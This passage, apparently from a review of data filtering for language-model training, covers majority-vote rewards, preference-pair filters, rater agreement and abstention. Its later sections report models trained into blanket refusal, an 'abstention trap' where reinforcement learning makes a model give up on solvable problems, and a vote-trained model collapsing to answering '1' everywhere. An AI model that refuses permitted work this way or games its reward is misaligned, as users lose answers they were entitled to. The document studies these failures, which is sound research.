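A filter's mistakes may resemble the length rule more than the random flips, because a filter applies one rule to every problem. If it tends to discard correct solutions that are long or low-confidence, it does so throughout the batch. This is an inference, since Wilson and colleagues did not test filters.

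Their results for confidence-based rewards fit this idea. Using the most confident answer instead of the most common one gave agreement of 0.975. Rewarding confidence directly gave 0.97 after correcting for length, and between 0.76 and 0.79 for two Llama models. A filter that drops a correct solution should do less harm per mistake than a reward that marks it wrong, because dropping it removes a useful training signal without adding a harmful one.

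The comparison with gold labels leaves out problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because gold labels produce no update there. This excluded 92 of the 256 problems in the main batch. Majority voting can still produce an update on a problem the model never solves, and that update always reinforces a wrong answer. The evidence that errors cancel therefore doesn't cover the problems hardest for the model.

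Gold labels also ended ahead of votes. Before training, the majority answer among 64 attempts was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with gold labels. Doubling the number of problems per step did not clearly close an earlier gap. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

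They expect voting to fail when the model makes the same error on many problems, or when training keeps returning to the same problems. The collapses fit both predictions. The model that learned to answer "1" made the same mistake everywhere, and the AIME25 training that ended at zero accuracy was scheduled to make 240 passes through the same 30 problems. Wilson and colleagues used 256 problems per step from a much larger collection, and trained only for a short time.

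### Effects on the variety of answers

Because voting rewards agreement, it might leave a model with fewer ways to succeed. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Yan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on AIME25 and then tested it on problems from AMC, an easier contest.

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 |
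|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2% | 67.5% |
| After plain voting | 27.3% | 54.2% |
| After SCRL | 27.5% | 60.2% |

Both methods improved the typical attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts. SCRL, which abstains when the vote is weak and spares some rare answers, reduced it by about half as much as plain voting. On MATH-500 and Minerva, the scores for 16 attempts changed by less than two points.

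Training on votes doesn't always reduce variety. Wilson and colleagues tested their models on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500 after ten training steps. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 86.2% of them after training on votes and 85.5% after training on gold labels. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, proof-checked votes beat gold labels. Averaged over mathematics tests that allowed between 4 and 16 attempts, the smallest model solved 59.4% of problems after training with proof-checked votes and 55.4% after training with gold labels. The number of different answers per problem stayed high throughout training with proof-checked votes, but with plain voting it quickly fell toward one.

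These measures also look only at final answers, so they wouldn't reveal a loss of unusual methods.

### Filtering over repeated rounds

When a model's filtered output becomes the next round's training data, the filter's bias can compound, as in the example of the geometry proofs. The direction depends on which outputs the filter tends to keep. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, cites a 2024 study by Yanzhu Guo and colleagues in which a filter for linguistically acceptable text made diversity fall faster. Mitchell attributes this to such filters keeping conventional text and discarding inventive text.

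Mitchell tested filters with the opposite preference over six rounds of training. In each round, a version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them to produce the next version. One series of models trained on a random half, another on the documents the model had been least certain about while writing, and a third on those with the highest entropy rate, a measure of how little a text repeats itself.

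To estimate the entropy rate, Mitchell finds the shortest sequence of words starting at each position that has not already appeared in the document. If a document has n words and the lengths of these sequences are Λᵢ, the estimate is

H = n log₂ n / Σ Λᵢ.

Repetitive text has long matches with earlier text, so it gets a low score. The calculation uses only the text, not any model's confidence.

After six rounds, the entropy-rate filter gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary than random selection. Selecting uncertain documents did not significantly improve either measure. After one round of training, the documents' uncertainty scores were nearly identical, so selecting by them was close to selecting at random. A filter that favors low-confidence text can therefore still fail to protect unusual text.

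The entropy-rate filter slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. The documents it chose from the original model's output averaged 3.98 bits per word. By the sixth round, output from the filtered series averaged 1.43, compared with 0.79 for random selection. The gain was limited to wording. Scores on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 72.9% to about 65% in all three series, and tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant difference between the series.

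## Filtering human preferences by difficulty and agreement

Much of the training that shapes a chatbot's behavior uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two replies, and a record of which reply someone preferred. Pairs can be filtered by how hard it is for a model to predict the recorded choice, or by whether several people made the same choice.

### How a pair trains a model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model in training, π, with the model it started from, π_ref. For a prompt x with preferred reply y₁ and rejected reply y₂, the loss is

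−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. This is the same loss as a reward model's, except that each of the two terms takes the place of a reply's score. A term is positive if training has made that reply more probable.

### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, proposed dropping the pairs that a model finds hardest. Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

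1. Split the pairs at random into two halves and train a separate reference model on each half with ordinary DPO. Repeat this with two more random splits, for six reference models in total.
2. Compute each pair's loss under the three reference models that did not train on it. The average of the three is the pair's validation loss.
3. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest validation loss, from easiest to hardest.

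A model can memorize a wrong label, which lowers its training loss and hides the error. Validation loss avoids this problem because the models that rank a pair were not trained on it. But this also puts rare pairs at a disadvantage. If a pair is the only one of its kind, the models that rank it have never trained on anything like it.

The main experiment kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The table shows the results, in percent, for two small open models. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's reply to one from a version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard uses more difficult requests. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

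| | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 percentage points in win rate comes from the first row. Part of that gain comes from longer replies, which judge models tend to favor. Adjusting for length reduces it to 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues also took the ordinary DPO scores from another paper and chose how much data to keep partly by testing on AlpacaEval's prompts. But in a more controlled comparison they ran, with four models and the same training settings throughout, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points. The benefit on this kind of test therefore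 looks real, although no one seems to have replicated it independently.

The best share of data to keep depends on the model. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, it was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. These figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model. If the trend continues, a rule that suits a small model would discard many pairs that a large one could learn from. The 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs than with its own.

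### Are the hardest pairs mislabeled?

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explained the harm by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in the smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause.

The test can rule out only an extreme version of that explanation, because reversing all the labels reduces errors only when more than half of them are wrong. If a quarter of the hardest pairs had wrong labels, reversing every label would leave three quarters wrong.

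A second test reversed only the labels that a separate reward model classified as wrong. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by just 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama. These small gains are better evidence that many of the harmful pairs had correct labels, though this depends on how well the reward model could detect errors.

Some of the hardest pairs were mislabeled. Gao and colleagues print the three pairs with the highest validation loss and judge two of them to be labeled wrong. Dropping hard pairs also helped more on UltraFeedback, which has known label errors, than on the smaller, cleaner dataset. The filter most likely removed both mislabeled pairs and correctly labeled ones that the models could not use.

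### What the easy pairs leave out

In the paper's three easiest examples, the rejected reply is full of giggling and bouncing, while the preferred one answers the question plainly. Near the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks are harder. One is to add an 8-digit and a 15-digit number, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino. Judging by these examples, a model that trains only on the easier pairs would get more practice in avoiding obviously bad replies than in arithmetic or less common languages.

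A few printed pairs can't establish this, but the mathematics scores are consistent with it. Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO on GSM8K for all four models, by 15.9 points for Mistral, 6.1 for Llama, 2.4 for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop partly to the loss of hard mathematical pairs. They also found that Mistral often reached the right answer but wrote it in a chatty style that the scoring software rejected. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up from 14.5% to 28.6%.

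Scores on Arena-Hard rose, so the filter did not make the models worse at difficult requests in general. None of the paper's nine tests measures safety or the handling of unusual requests, so the filter's effect on those is unknown.

A filter based on difficulty will probably tend to drop the same pairs each time. Gao and colleagues tracked when models learned to tell the better reply from the worse one in each of 300 test pairs. The order was much the same across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets. Repeating the filtering with new random splits is therefore unlikely to bring the dropped pairs back.

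### When harder or messier pairs help

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) filtered five public preference datasets. A language model rated every prompt for quality and difficulty, and a reward model scored both replies. The first version of the filter kept a pair only if its prompt was rated good or excellent and not "very easy", and if the reward model scored the preferred reply higher than the other. It also dropped pairs whose preferred reply had a relatively low score.

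The table compares versions of a Llama model trained on the best of the original datasets, on the filtered mix, and on the filtered mix with 20,000 pairs added back.

| | Best original dataset | First filter | With pairs added back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests | 54.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| Following instructions | 80.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| Writing code | 67.2 | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 22.7 | 21.2 | 23.6 |

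The first filter raised the average score slightly but lowered the scores for code, mathematics and following instructions. A second model, Qwen, also scored lower on code and following instructions but higher on mathematics.

Djuhera and colleagues suspected the filter had removed too many useful pairs. By their count, reasoning tasks made up 19.0% of the best original dataset but only 5.8% of the filtered mix. They first added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs about reasoning or finding information, some with prompts of average quality. Scores improved after each addition.

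Their counts of task types can't all be right, because the published percentages imply that adding the last 3,000 pairs increased the number of reasoning and information pairs by about 14,000. The test scores don't depend on those counts, so they remain good evidence that the first filter discarded useful data. However, when the researchers added pairs back, they still required the reward model to agree with the label. The experiment is therefore evidence against strict rules about prompt quality and reward scores, but it provides little evidence about requiring agreement.

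This filter dropped the easiest prompts and Selective DPO drops the hardest pairs, but the results are compatible because a hard prompt can produce an easy pair. If one reply to a difficult proof question is careful and the other is gibberish, most models can rank them correctly. Two good replies to a simple request may be much harder to rank. Filtering pairs by validation loss therefore keeps some difficult questions but removes many pairs whose replies are close in quality.

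### Why raters disagree

Some filters use agreement among raters instead of the model's loss. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how often raters disagree in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, with four raters for each pair. After setting aside cases in which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference, the researchers found that raters preferred different replies in 39% of pairs. The figure was 24% for HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each.

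They then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
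| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The percentages come from small samples and depend on judgment, since the researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify the disagreements. Even so, most of these disagreements don't look like careless mistakes. For example, two people comparing poems about refried beans can prefer different ones without either being wrong.

Agreement filters are already in use. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which reduces it from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000. Dropping disputes over length may do little harm, but dropping disputes over taste and ambiguous requests removes cases with more than one good answer, and those are the cases that could teach a model that unconventional answers are acceptable.

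Keeping the disputed pairs and labeling them by majority vote doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that when raters split, standard reward models still favored one reply almost as strongly as when raters agreed. Training on each rater's choice separately didn't fix the problem. A comparison between an agreement filter and majority labels could therefore show no difference in variety because both had suppressed the minority view.

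### Experts, crowdworkers and chance

Each pair of replies in MultiPref has two ratings from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, which are the pairs an agreement filter would treat as most reliable. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a label, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

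The 9.2% does not by itself show that experts and crowdworkers want different things, because chance could produce a similar figure. If every rater, expert or not, had an 80% chance of preferring reply A, two raters would sometimes both choose B by luck. When two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers did too, the pairs would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Jha does not compare the groups with pairs of raters drawn from a single pool, which would separate chance from expertise. Whether the cause is chance or expertise, agreement between two people is weak evidence that a preference is settled.

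Filtering by agreement would also discard a lot of data, since the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs. On a broader set of pairs, disagreement between the groups was 48% when the two models that wrote the replies were of similar quality and 51% when they were far apart. The filter will therefore also drop pairs whose replies differ in quality.

Some filters replace people with judge models. Jha tested three, and all of them matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. If that holds for other judges, filtering by agreement with a model would shift the data slightly toward what crowdworkers prefer. Swapping the order of the two replies also reversed the judges' choices in 24% to 45% of cases.

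### Disagreement about safety

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined disputed pairs in MultiPref and found that 16% involved a refusal on safety grounds. In one pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one reply rejects the idea while the other lists some methods. An agreement filter would drop this pair, along with anything a model could learn from it about when to refuse. To show that such filters drop safety-related pairs more often than others, the researchers would also need to know how common those pairs are among undisputed ones.

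In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item than usual. One part of the dataset has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States to rate every conversation, and a trust and safety expert supplied a gold label for each conversation. They later excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This filter targets careless raters without penalizing those who often disagree with the majority.

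Most annotation projects use only three to five raters. Suppose that 30% of people would call a certain conversation unsafe. Five random raters would unanimously call it safe 17% of the time and unanimously call it unsafe 0.2% of the time. A filter that requires unanimity would usually drop the conversation, and when it kept it, the label would be "safe" in about 99% of cases. This is harmless if the 30% are overcautious, but if they have noticed a real danger that others missed, the filtered data will almost never include their warning. A majority vote without a filter would do only a little better, since it would label the conversation unsafe 16% of the time.

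Agreement also varied with the raters' backgrounds. By two measures, Aroyo and colleagues found significantly more agreement among White raters than among other groups and significantly less among multiracial raters. By another measure, Latine raters agreed most. The same filter could therefore keep different conversations depending on whom a company hired and how it measured agreement, though these differences don't show who was right. Researchers could use the dataset to check whether an agreement filter drops conversations that the expert labeled unsafe, but Aroyo and colleagues designed it to study disagreement and did not test filters.

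Common evaluations could miss this kind of harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that judge models tend to pick a winner even when people disagree, and that they can penalize a model for refusing an unsafe request or asking what an ambiguous one means. A higher win rate on a test like AlpacaEval is therefore poor evidence that a model handles such requests well.

### An agreement filter that people checked

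The best evidence for agreement filters comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, most of them labeled by models, and used 26 million to train a series of reward models. Two earlier reward models did much of the filtering. One was trained only on labels that people had verified with search engines and other tools. The other was trained on labels from language models that were first shown similar human-labeled examples.

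The main agreement rule kept a pair only if its label matched the choice of the human-trained reward model and the choice of either the other reward model or a group of language models. The researchers also tried training on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

People judged random samples to check the filter. They agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of the labels it had reversed. When two older reward models replaced the new ones, agreement was only 71% and 60%.

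If these rates hold for all 40 million pairs, about 22.4 million of the 26 million kept pairs have correct labels, as do about 1.1 million of the 14 million rejected pairs. By this rough estimate, the filter discarded about 5% of correctly labeled pairs and 78% of incorrectly labeled ones. That is much better than most of the image filters that drop high-loss examples. But these are averages over all types of requests, and the filter could have discarded a much larger share of correct pairs for some types, such as creative writing or disputed safety cases. Liu and colleagues don't report the rates by type.

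Their reward models did well on some cases where a bias toward convention should hurt. In the hard part of a test called RM-Bench, the better reply has the less appealing style. An earlier 8-billion-parameter model from the same company picked the better reply 49.3% of the time, about chance, while the new model of the same size picked it 86.5% of the time. On questions with many equally correct answers, the new model scored 81.2, compared with 74.1 for the earlier one, though several larger models from other groups scored higher. On safety, it scored 96.7, compared with 93.3.

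The two models differ in many ways besides the filter, including the amount of data. A more controlled experiment compared versions of the training data after eight rounds of collection. Reward models trained on unfiltered data averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks. Filtering by agreement with a reward model and language models, without human guidance, raised the average to 74.2. When carefully checked human labels guided the filter, the average was 79.0, and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 83.0.

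The first stage of the project also favored difficult pairs. When the current reward model got a human-labeled pair wrong, the software retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labeling. It retrieved fewer when the model was right and confident. No experiment isolates the effect of this rule, but the overall results show that a method can succeed while favoring hard pairs, provided that it improves their labels before training on them.

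### When raters agree on the familiar answer

Agreement among raters is useful only if their shared tendencies lead them to prefer better answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that one such tendency often doesn't. They call it "typicality bias", a systematic preference for familiar text, and report finding it in preference datasets. Related evidence shows that raters favor text to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct replies, which suggests that they are not rewarding accuracy alone.

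An agreement filter can turn a mild bias toward conventional answers into a strong one. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good proofs, one familiar and one unusual, and each rater independently has a 65% chance of preferring the familiar one. With one rater per pair, the familiar proof is preferred in 65% of pairs. If four raters judge each pair and a filter keeps only the pairs on which all four agree, that share rises to 92%, because the odds are (65/35)⁴, or about 12 to 1. The remaining pairs look more reliable, and the unusual proof looks clearly worse even though it is equally good.

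The same arithmetic explains why agreement filters work. If one proof contains an error and each rater has a 65% chance of noticing it, keeping only the labels on which four raters agree raises the share that are correct from 65% to 92%. The filter amplifies whatever the raters share, whether skill or taste.

The effect carries over to the trained model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives the standard formula for the best result of preference training, in which an answer's probability is proportional to

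π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the reward. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref(y|x). Two answers of equal quality then end up with probabilities proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + α/β. If the starting model gives the familiar proof 70% of the time and the unusual one 30%, and α equals β, the familiar proof's share rises to 84%.

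Under the Bradley–Terry formula, keeping only pairs on which four independent raters agree multiplies every difference in reward by four. This raises the exponent from 2 to 5 and the familiar proof's share from 84% to nearly 99%. Making β four times as large would cancel this exactly, so in this simple model the damage comes from filtering without adjusting the rest of training. But real raters differ from one another, so no single adjustment would fit all of them.

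Repeated selection can add to the effect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated rounds of training in which a filter selected data by comparing it with a limited reference set. When each round's data replaced the last, the smallest group in a mixture vanished at sample sizes of 100 and 300, and nearly vanished at 500. Adding new data to the old preserved more variety, but not all of it. In a separate simulation with many extreme values, a measure of spread stayed near 2.0 when data accumulated without selection but fell to about 0.24 with selection. The simulations used simple mathematical distributions, so they show what can happen to a minority style of answer, but not how fast it would happen in a language model.

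But preference training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less diverse but had no meaningful effect on diversity in following instructions. *Verbalized Sampling* also proposes recovering variety without retraining by prompting a model to state probabilities for its possible answers. To the extent that this works, preference training has made less familiar answers unlikely but hasn't removed them from the model.

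Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can even restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured how often two answers from a model to the same survey question matched, compared with two answers from people in the same demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of four small models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on about 3,000 real answers, all four were within 10% of the human rate. Training on only a few examples sometimes made the match rate worse at first, and one model reached 2.2 times the human rate before it recovered.

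That study fine-tuned models on answers that reflected the variety of the people the models were meant to imitate. Data filtered for agreement may not reflect that variety.

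## Abstention by labelers and by models

Abstention can happen at three points. A labeler can skip a case, as the experts who checked Humanity's Last Exam in effect did with the 689 questions they could not settle. A training method can skip an example, as some majority-vote methods do when agreement is low. And a deployed model can decline to answer a user.

Labelers can skip a case, a training run can ignore a label, and a deployed model can refuse to answer, but only the refusal directly protects a user from a wrong answer. A case that labelers skip has no label for any model to learn from, while later training runs can still use a label that one run ignored. A deployed model's refusal doesn't change training data by itself, but it can if developers build the next dataset from the cases the model answered.

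### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to answer takes its name from C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper formalized the trade-off between errors and refusals. If a model is right with probability p, the expected cost of answering is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Answering is worthwhile if that is no more than the cost of abstaining, so the model should answer when

p ≥ 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error).

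If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. If the penalty for an error is 20, as it might be for a missed tumor, the model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident.

Requiring 99% confidence on high-stakes scans but only 80% on routine ones is sensible in deployment, because a doctor can look at the scans the model abstains on. When the same rule selects training data, it removes a larger share of the high-stakes scans. Suppose a dataset has 900 routine scans and 100 high-stakes ones, and a model labels both kinds equally well. Its confidence is at least 99% on half of each kind, and between 80% and 99% on another 35%. The rule keeps 765 routine scans but only 50 high-stakes ones, so the high-stakes share falls from 10% to about 6%. A single confidence threshold would have kept both kinds at the same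 rate.

A wrong label does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, because one wrong label among thousands shifts the model only slightly, and correct labels on similar scans can outweigh it. If 90% of the labels on the 35 extra high-stakes scans are right, dropping them loses about 32 correct labels to avoid three or four wrong ones. A high threshold in deployment therefore doesn't justify an equally high one in training.

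### A classifier that abstains during training

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, built an image classifier that can abstain while it trains. Their deep abstaining classifier has the usual output for each class and an extra one, a, for the probability of abstaining. Its loss on an example is

(1 − a)L + α log[1/(1 − a)],

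where L is the ordinary loss after rescaling the class probabilities to add up to one, and α sets the penalty for abstaining. If α is very large, the classifier never abstains. If α is close to zero, it can abstain on everything at almost no cost.

For a fixed L, the value of a that minimizes this loss is zero when L is below α, and 1 − α/L otherwise. With α = 1, an image with a loss of 2 gets an abstention probability of 50%, and one with a loss of 4.6 gets 78%. The classifier's only input is the image, so its abstention probability depends on the average loss across images it can't distinguish.

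Thulasidasan and colleagues tested the abstaining classifier by adding a smudge to 10% of their training images and giving those images random labels. This lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from over 82% to under 75%. The abstaining classifier learned to abstain on nearly all smudged test images and very few others. It classified the same images correctly without the smudge, so it had learned to abstain because of the smudge, which signaled a bad label, and not because the subject was difficult.

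In a second experiment, the researchers gave every monkey image a random label. The classifier abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. Abstaining is better than guessing, but the researchers did not drop those images and retrain, as they had with the smudged ones, because that would have removed monkeys from the data altogether.

The classifier also worked as a filter for random label errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels randomized, it removed 24% of the images, and a new network trained on the rest scored 92.9%, compared with 88.9% without filtering. With 60% of CIFAR-100 labels randomized, it removed 77% of the images, including, by the published figures, about 44% of the correctly labeled ones. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 57.2%, but removing only the mislabeled images would have raised it to 69.5%. Only 3% of the remaining labels were wrong, so most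 of that gap probably comes from the loss of correctly labeled images.

The abstention rate is hard to control. Thulasidasan and colleagues proved that with a fixed α, long training drives it to either 100% or 0%. The classifier either abstains on everything and stops learning, or eventually memorizes the wrong labels, so their loss becomes too low to justify abstaining. The researchers therefore raised α during training and used a set of clean labels to decide when to stop.

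Later methods kept the learned abstention output. In *RISAN*, Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) developed one such method for two-class problems and reported that it was robust to label noise. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) applied a similar idea to language models by starting each training response with a marker for "refuse" or "respond". The probability of the refusal marker serves as a confidence score. Developers can adjust the level of caution after training by changing the threshold, rather than fixing it through their choice of data.

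### Groups that get worse as a model refuses more

Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and confidence that is accurate on average can be badly wrong for a particular group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with one answer, and defined a group for each combination of cue and correct answer. The table shows the group on which models tended to do worst.

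| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group | Its accuracy as refusals rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Chest tube or other device | Patients with fluid but no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
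| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Words such as "never" | Neutral pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, when the model abstained on half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. A second measure of confidence gave similar results.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each case a margin, which is the model's confidence in its answer, made negative if the answer is wrong. Refusing uncertain cases removes those with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, refusing more cases raises accuracy on the group's remaining cases when its accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below.

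For example, suppose the margins have a mean of 1 for 95% of cases and −0.25 for a small group making up the other 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, a threshold of 1 means the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 88%. Accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 82% to 94% overall but falls from 40% to 32% for the small group. The model is most confident about members of that group when the misleading cue is strongest, and it gets those cases wrong. If its remaining answers became pseudo-labels, about two thirds of that group's labels would be wrong.

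Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its refusals without regard to group. The real models did worse on the worst group, even where refusals helped that group. Their analysis implies that the larger the initial gap between groups, the harder it is to match the hypothetical model.

They then trained models to minimize the loss of whichever group had the highest average loss. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any refusals, and refusals then raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. The groups' margins had also become similar, so one threshold affected them in much the same way. Equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this, because two groups can have the same accuracy but different patterns of confidence. The method requires knowing each training example's group.

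The X-ray result matters most for high-stakes cases. Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so patients who have fluid but no tube may be undiagnosed. A model that relies on the tube can be confident that these patients are healthy, so a confidence threshold will not send them to a doctor.

### Refused cases that never get a label

Suppose a hospital's model diagnoses scans only when it is confident, doctors confirm or correct those diagnoses, and the hospital trains the next version on the results. If a specialist diagnoses the scans the model skips, and the hospital adds those diagnoses to the data, the hard cases get the best labels. If nobody records a diagnosis, those cases never enter the training set, and the next model will probably be just as unsure about them. Lenders face the same problem, because they never learn whether an applicant they rejected would have repaid.

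A common way of teaching language models to admit ignorance goes further by overwriting existing labels. The model first answers every training question. Developers then replace the correct reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong, and fine-tune the model on the result. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that this lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.1% to 28.6%.

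Zhu and colleagues found two causes. Some questions that the model represents in almost the same way had opposite targets, one an answer and the other a refusal. The model's knowledge also changes during training, while the targets stay fixed. To measure this change, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on questions it already answered reliably. The probability it gave to the right answer rose on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where that probability had been below one half. The model could therefore improve on many questions that looked unknown at the start, but the standard method would have trained it to refuse them.

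The remedy is to teach refusal only on questions where the model is unsure and not improving, which reduced unnecessary refusals. But it drops questions from the data when the model is improving on them, instead of restoring their reference answers, so it also filters out correct feedback.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Recent work more often teaches abstention through reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets a fixed confidence threshold of 50%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for a wrong answer adjustable. With a penalty of λ, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability p of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 4 therefore gives Chow's 80% threshold, and a penalty of 99 gives a threshold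 of 99%.

These thresholds apply to the model's current ability, which training is supposed to improve. If a model gets a kind of problem right 20% of the time, attempts earn −0.6 on average under the *TruthRL* reward and abstaining earns 0. Training then favors abstaining, even if practice would have raised the model's accuracy to 70%. Once the model always abstains, it produces no correct attempts to reinforce, which is the missing-label problem within a single training run. *KARL* (2026) describes this as an "abstention trap" that occurs early in training, before models have explored correct answers.

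Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reproduced the trap in a maze where a small network could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. The goal was always reachable. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, retreating earned c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. The network initially succeeded about 20% of the time. With c at 0.3 or above, standard reinforcement learning soon made it retreat every time, and with c at 0.1 it stopped retreating. Constant retreat is hard to escape because the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of doing anything else.

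Their solution is to maximize

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error. Because of the logarithm, raising p_S from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so a model that nearly always abstains still has a strong incentive to try.

The method needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it protects the hardest problems least. The language-model experiments used 32 attempts per problem, and a problem that the model solves 1% of the time would produce no success in 72% of batches that size. If some attempts in a batch without successes abstain, the update can only favor abstaining. In the maze, with c at 0.8, the network still collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts but not with 64.

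Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with five levels of caution, each set by a phrase in the prompt. On recent AIME contests, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts and correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. On balance, about 4% of the additional refusals replaced correct answers, so the model was good at choosing when to refuse. But at most 20.9% of its attempts had been correct before, so it still lost at least a seventh of its correct answers. Users can recover most of these by asking for less caution, since the same model was also trained to answer everything.

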